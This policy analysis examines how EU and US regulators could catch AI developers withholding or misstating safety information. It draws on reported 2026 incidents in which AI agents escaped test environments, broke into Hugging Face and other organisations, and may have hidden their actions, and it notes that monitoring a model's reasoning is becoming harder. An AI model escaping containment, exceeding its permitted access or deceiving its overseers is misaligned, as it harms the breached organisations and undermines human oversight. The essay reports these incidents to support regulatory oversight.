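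Companies can also exaggerate how dangerous their models are. When some in the industry warned that AI might one day wipe out humanity, EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen replied such statements could be marketing, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). She added that a company that considers its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market.

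### The incidents of summer 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its models had done it during an internal test of their hacking ability. By the end of the month, Anthropic had admitted that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Hugging Face told the public about the break-in before OpenAI did. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists questions that OpenAI's first account did not answer, including how long the company took to notice the break-in and whether it had seen similar incidents before. The answers would show whether OpenAI was slow to detect the break-in or delayed telling the public after it knew.

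Accounts of how the EU learned of the breach seem to conflict. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI did notify the AI Office.

Both accounts could be true. OpenAI may have notified the Office after publishing its post, or the Office may have received a confidential notice that Benifei knew nothing about. If the incident was a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, OpenAI had five days to report it after learning that its models were involved. Euractiv doesn't date the notice, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met that deadline. It is less clear whether Anthropic filed a formal report at all.

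OpenAI did not report two other incidents. In September, independent security researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had looked for a way to exploit a security flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case but had received no formal incident report. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' allegation. OpenAI also filed no report about its agents' use of a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

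In the RubyGems case, OpenAI may have shared information selectively or acted out of ignorance, depending on what it knew in May. Its internal records from that month should help settle the question, and the AI Office can demand them.

According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about the break-ins did not satisfy the Office. The Office's formal requests included questions about effects in the EU, which matter because the companies may be able to argue that the Act doesn't apply.

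### The dispute over testing

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer, thinks the exemption covers both incidents. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test, according to Bot Mutiny. The Commission argues that the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market. It also told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including this kind of testing, might count as placing it on the market.

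The argument about effects fits the Act's purpose, because a hacked company suffers the same harm whether or not the model that hacked it was on sale. The argument about internal use is too broad. Every test is an internal use, so if internal use counted as placing a model on the market, the exemption would cover very little.

The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but this may not help the Commission with an accidental escape, which is a poor fit for that category. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes such testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval.

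OpenAI may have a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol. MLex describes the escaped models as unreleased, but Arnold and Llerena report that the agents ran on Sol as well as on an unreleased model. If Sol was already on the EU market, Article 55 required OpenAI to assess the model's risks and report its serious incidents, even though the company had switched off Sol's usual filters for the test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones.

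Legislators could settle the question. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Commission's plan to judge each incident separately "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act will need updating if the exemption does cover escapes, because the danger begins when a capable model exists, not when its developer releases it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for agents that leave a controlled environment.

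A wider law would also have drawbacks. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers may already count as providers without realising it, partly because the Act's distinction between a model and a system is unclear. If each dangerous test could lead to a fine, companies might also run fewer of them and so learn less about what their models can do. A narrow amendment could exempt contained tests but require developers to report any escape.

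If the companies win this argument, the AI Office could still ask about models on the market, but it might learn little about those that developers use only internally. Arnold and Llerena expect these to be the most capable models, often with fewer safeguards. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported that in September the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, reminded AI companies that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. The Commission's strongest threat would lose much of its force, because it can't recall a model that nobody has released.

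### Incident reports

A duty to report incidents gives the regulator information it would not have known to ask for, but only about failures the company has noticed and considers serious enough to report. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies now decide how, when and what to report after their models break out.

The simplest lawful way for a company to report less is to read the definition of a serious incident narrowly. The AI Act doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be, and Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be applying a fairly restrictive reading, since it reported only the worst of its three known incidents. But *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the Act may not have required even that report. If so, OpenAI did more than it had to, but its report told the AI Office little new because Hugging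 Face had already made the break-in public.

The three state laws are narrower. They list four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of these require actual harm. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena applied this definition to the Hugging Face breach and found it uncertain whether the breach met each condition. Nobody outside OpenAI could say whether the models had hidden their actions. The test seems to have been designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests arguably didn't apply. The link to catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, because the breach caused limited financial damage and injured nobody. A company would have to investigate an incident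 thoroughly before it knew whether to report it, although reports are meant to prompt investigations.

A company that reports an incident under these laws can still reveal very little, because the laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report more kinds of incident, including serious failures that haven't yet harmed anyone, and that regulators be able to demand details afterwards.

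Companies also need a reason to report problems. The Commission has published a template for reporting serious incidents, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This reassures companies only slightly, because a report can still lead to an investigation. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that no company is worse off for having looked for problems. They also want minimum standards for risk assessments, since a company that must report whatever its assessments find has a reason to assess less.

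Regulators have little experience to draw on. In July 2025 only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

### Evaluations and outside experts

Officials or outside experts who test a model themselves can discover things the company doesn't know. They can also repeat the company's tests to check its results. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support this work, according to Mätzler.

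Deep access matters because a customer's version of a model has filters that may hide what it can do. Evaluators who can switch off the filters, or work with the weights directly, learn much more. They still need to run many tests to find rare behaviour. If a model tries to leave its test environment once in 1,000 runs, evaluators have about a 10% chance of seeing it in 100 runs and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. The company may have recorded far more runs than that in its ordinary work, so its logs can be a better source than a new test.

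A provider can limit what an evaluation reveals without breaking any rule. It can supply only the version the Commission names, even if its own staff use a stronger one. It can also dispute an expert's independence and take the full time allowed for each reply. The Commission can reduce the problem by first asking which versions exist and then requesting access to the one that worries it most.

Where testing is voluntary, the company can also choose its testers or decline to have any. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Anthropic was free to make both decisions, which may have been reasonable.

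Some models are also becoming harder to evaluate. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6 Astra acknowledged that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI still released Astra, with the model's own good behaviour as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept a further loss in its ability to monitor reasoning.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

高 describes three channels the AI Office has opened for complaints and reports from people outside a company's legal department. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach that falls under the Office's sole authority. Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider's documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity. People who work with a provider can report breaches confidentially through a whistleblower tool.

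Whistleblowers are the best source on selective disclosure, because someone who worked on the tests knows which results the company left out. They can also tell the AI Office in a single email which document to demand. But they can't report what nobody in the company has noticed. Some may also misunderstand what they saw or have a grudge, so the Office must check their claims as well as the company's.

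A company can lawfully make whistleblowing harder by showing test results only to the few people who need them. This is sensible security, but fewer people could then report a problem, and the company could more easily guess who reported it. Many employees of the largest developers work in the US, where EU law may not protect them from dismissal. California protects staff who assess or manage critical safety incidents, which leaves out many engineers who might see something wrong.

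A business customer that runs a model millions of times may find faults that the developer's tests missed, and it knows whether it received the documents it needs. But it also depends on the developer, which could settle a complaint privately by fixing the problem only for that customer.

The AI Office shouldn't rely only on formal channels. A victim revealed the Hugging Face breach and independent researchers revealed the RubyGems case.

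Regulators could also compare what a company tells each of them, which would make it risky for the company to give different accounts. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. The Act's confidentiality rules allow the authority enforcing it and the FTC to share such information if an agreement protects it.

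### Independent audits

Comparing a company's original records with what it has told the regulator is a good way for an auditor to catch false information. The auditor can find out what the company left out only if they can ask for records that it didn't offer. Finding problems that the company itself doesn't know about requires new tests.

Large developers will have to pay for an annual independent audit in Illinois from 2028. Federal arrangements may start sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.)

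Under the Accord's timetable, the companies will choose their auditors a month before minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. They could agree on a narrow first audit that checks, for example, whether a safety committee exists and meets, but not whether it has ever delayed a model. The auditor could then truthfully report that it found no problems.

If a company's safety framework is vague, promising only "appropriate" testing for example, an auditor who checks only whether the company kept its promises has very little to check. If audits are annual, the auditor may also not examine a model until months after its release.

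A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also influence the result without asking for anything improper, because an auditor that finds too much may lose the client. In 2013 the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published an experiment on this problem in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hired the auditors who measured their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, though the true figures were typically higher. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

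The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Auditing AI companies is also harder than measuring smoke, and few people are qualified to do it. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the choice of auditor matters, and regulators could copy the method fairly cheaply. Companies could pay into a fund, and the state could choose an auditor for each company from an approved list.

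### The AI Office's capacity

All these checks require people to carry them out or read the results. The AI Office sent its first requests to more than 30 companies. If everyone in its 36-person evaluation unit had worked on the replies, there would have been about one person per company and nobody left to test models.

Pour Demain's target of at least 160 people by 2030 covers all of supervision, while the 36 people work in one unit, so the staffing gap is smaller than it looks. But developers release several models a year, so 2030 is a long time to wait. Outside experts can fill some of the gap, though the Office needs enough knowledgeable staff to tell them what to look for and judge their findings.

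A regulator with few staff can catch false information by checking a random sample of claims. Suppose a company's report contains 40 claims that officials could verify, and five are false. If the officials choose eight claims at random and check them thoroughly, they have about a 69% chance of finding at least one of the false ones. The company can't know in advance which claims they will choose, so it has a reason to be careful with all of them.

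Random checks of a company's claims don't reveal what the company left out. Officials have to know enough about testing to notice what is missing, so regulators need experienced staff as well as enough staff.

### A public list of judgement calls

Martino Lena proposes a less demanding way to expose what companies leave out. The AI Office would keep a public list of the points in a model's life where a developer must make a judgement that science alone can't settle. Developers would have to disclose what they decided at each point and why. The Office wouldn't prescribe the decisions, but it could compare them and challenge a company whose choices stood out.

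One of Martino Lena's examples is OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused a dangerous task, which left it unclear whether it could have done the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, so it risked overstating the model's abilities rather than missing a dangerous one. Martino Lena considers this defensible, and OpenAI partly disclosed it, but she objects that the safety report presents the choice as a technical detail. If another developer counted refusals as failures, its model would look safer on the same test, and few readers would know why.

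The list could work because an empty box is easy to see, which is also why a form for training data revealed more than an open-ended request did. It would be less effective against false information, because a company could give a reason that sounded good but wasn't the real one. Companies might also copy each other's explanations, as OpenAI and xAI seem to have done with parts of their training-data summaries.

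Martino Lena wants the next revision of the EU code to include the list, but it would then bind only signatories. The AI Office could partly address this by sending other providers the same questions in formal requests. It could also start with a short list, since all three of her examples come from public documents.

### EU teams inside the companies

Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI developers. A resident team could see tests that never appear in a report and hear about an escape on the day it happened. It would also be much better placed than an annual auditor to notice if a company stopped looking for a particular problem.

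The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and limits how long each can stay at one site, partly so that they don't become too close to the staff. Resident inspectors at AI developers would face the same danger of capture, and the developers might also offer them better-paid jobs.

The practical obstacles are larger. Placing four people at each of five companies would take 20 staff, more than half as many as the evaluation unit has now. The largest developers also do much of their work in the US, where the EU can't station officials without the consent of the company and probably of the American government. A company that agreed could still decide which meetings the team attended and hold the important ones elsewhere.

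Martino Lena objects instead that extra experts would still judge a model by standards its developer had set. A team with her list would at least know which decisions to ask about, and could check the company's stated reasons against what its staff had said at the time. But the AI Office could start using the list without a team, long before it had enough people to send to California.
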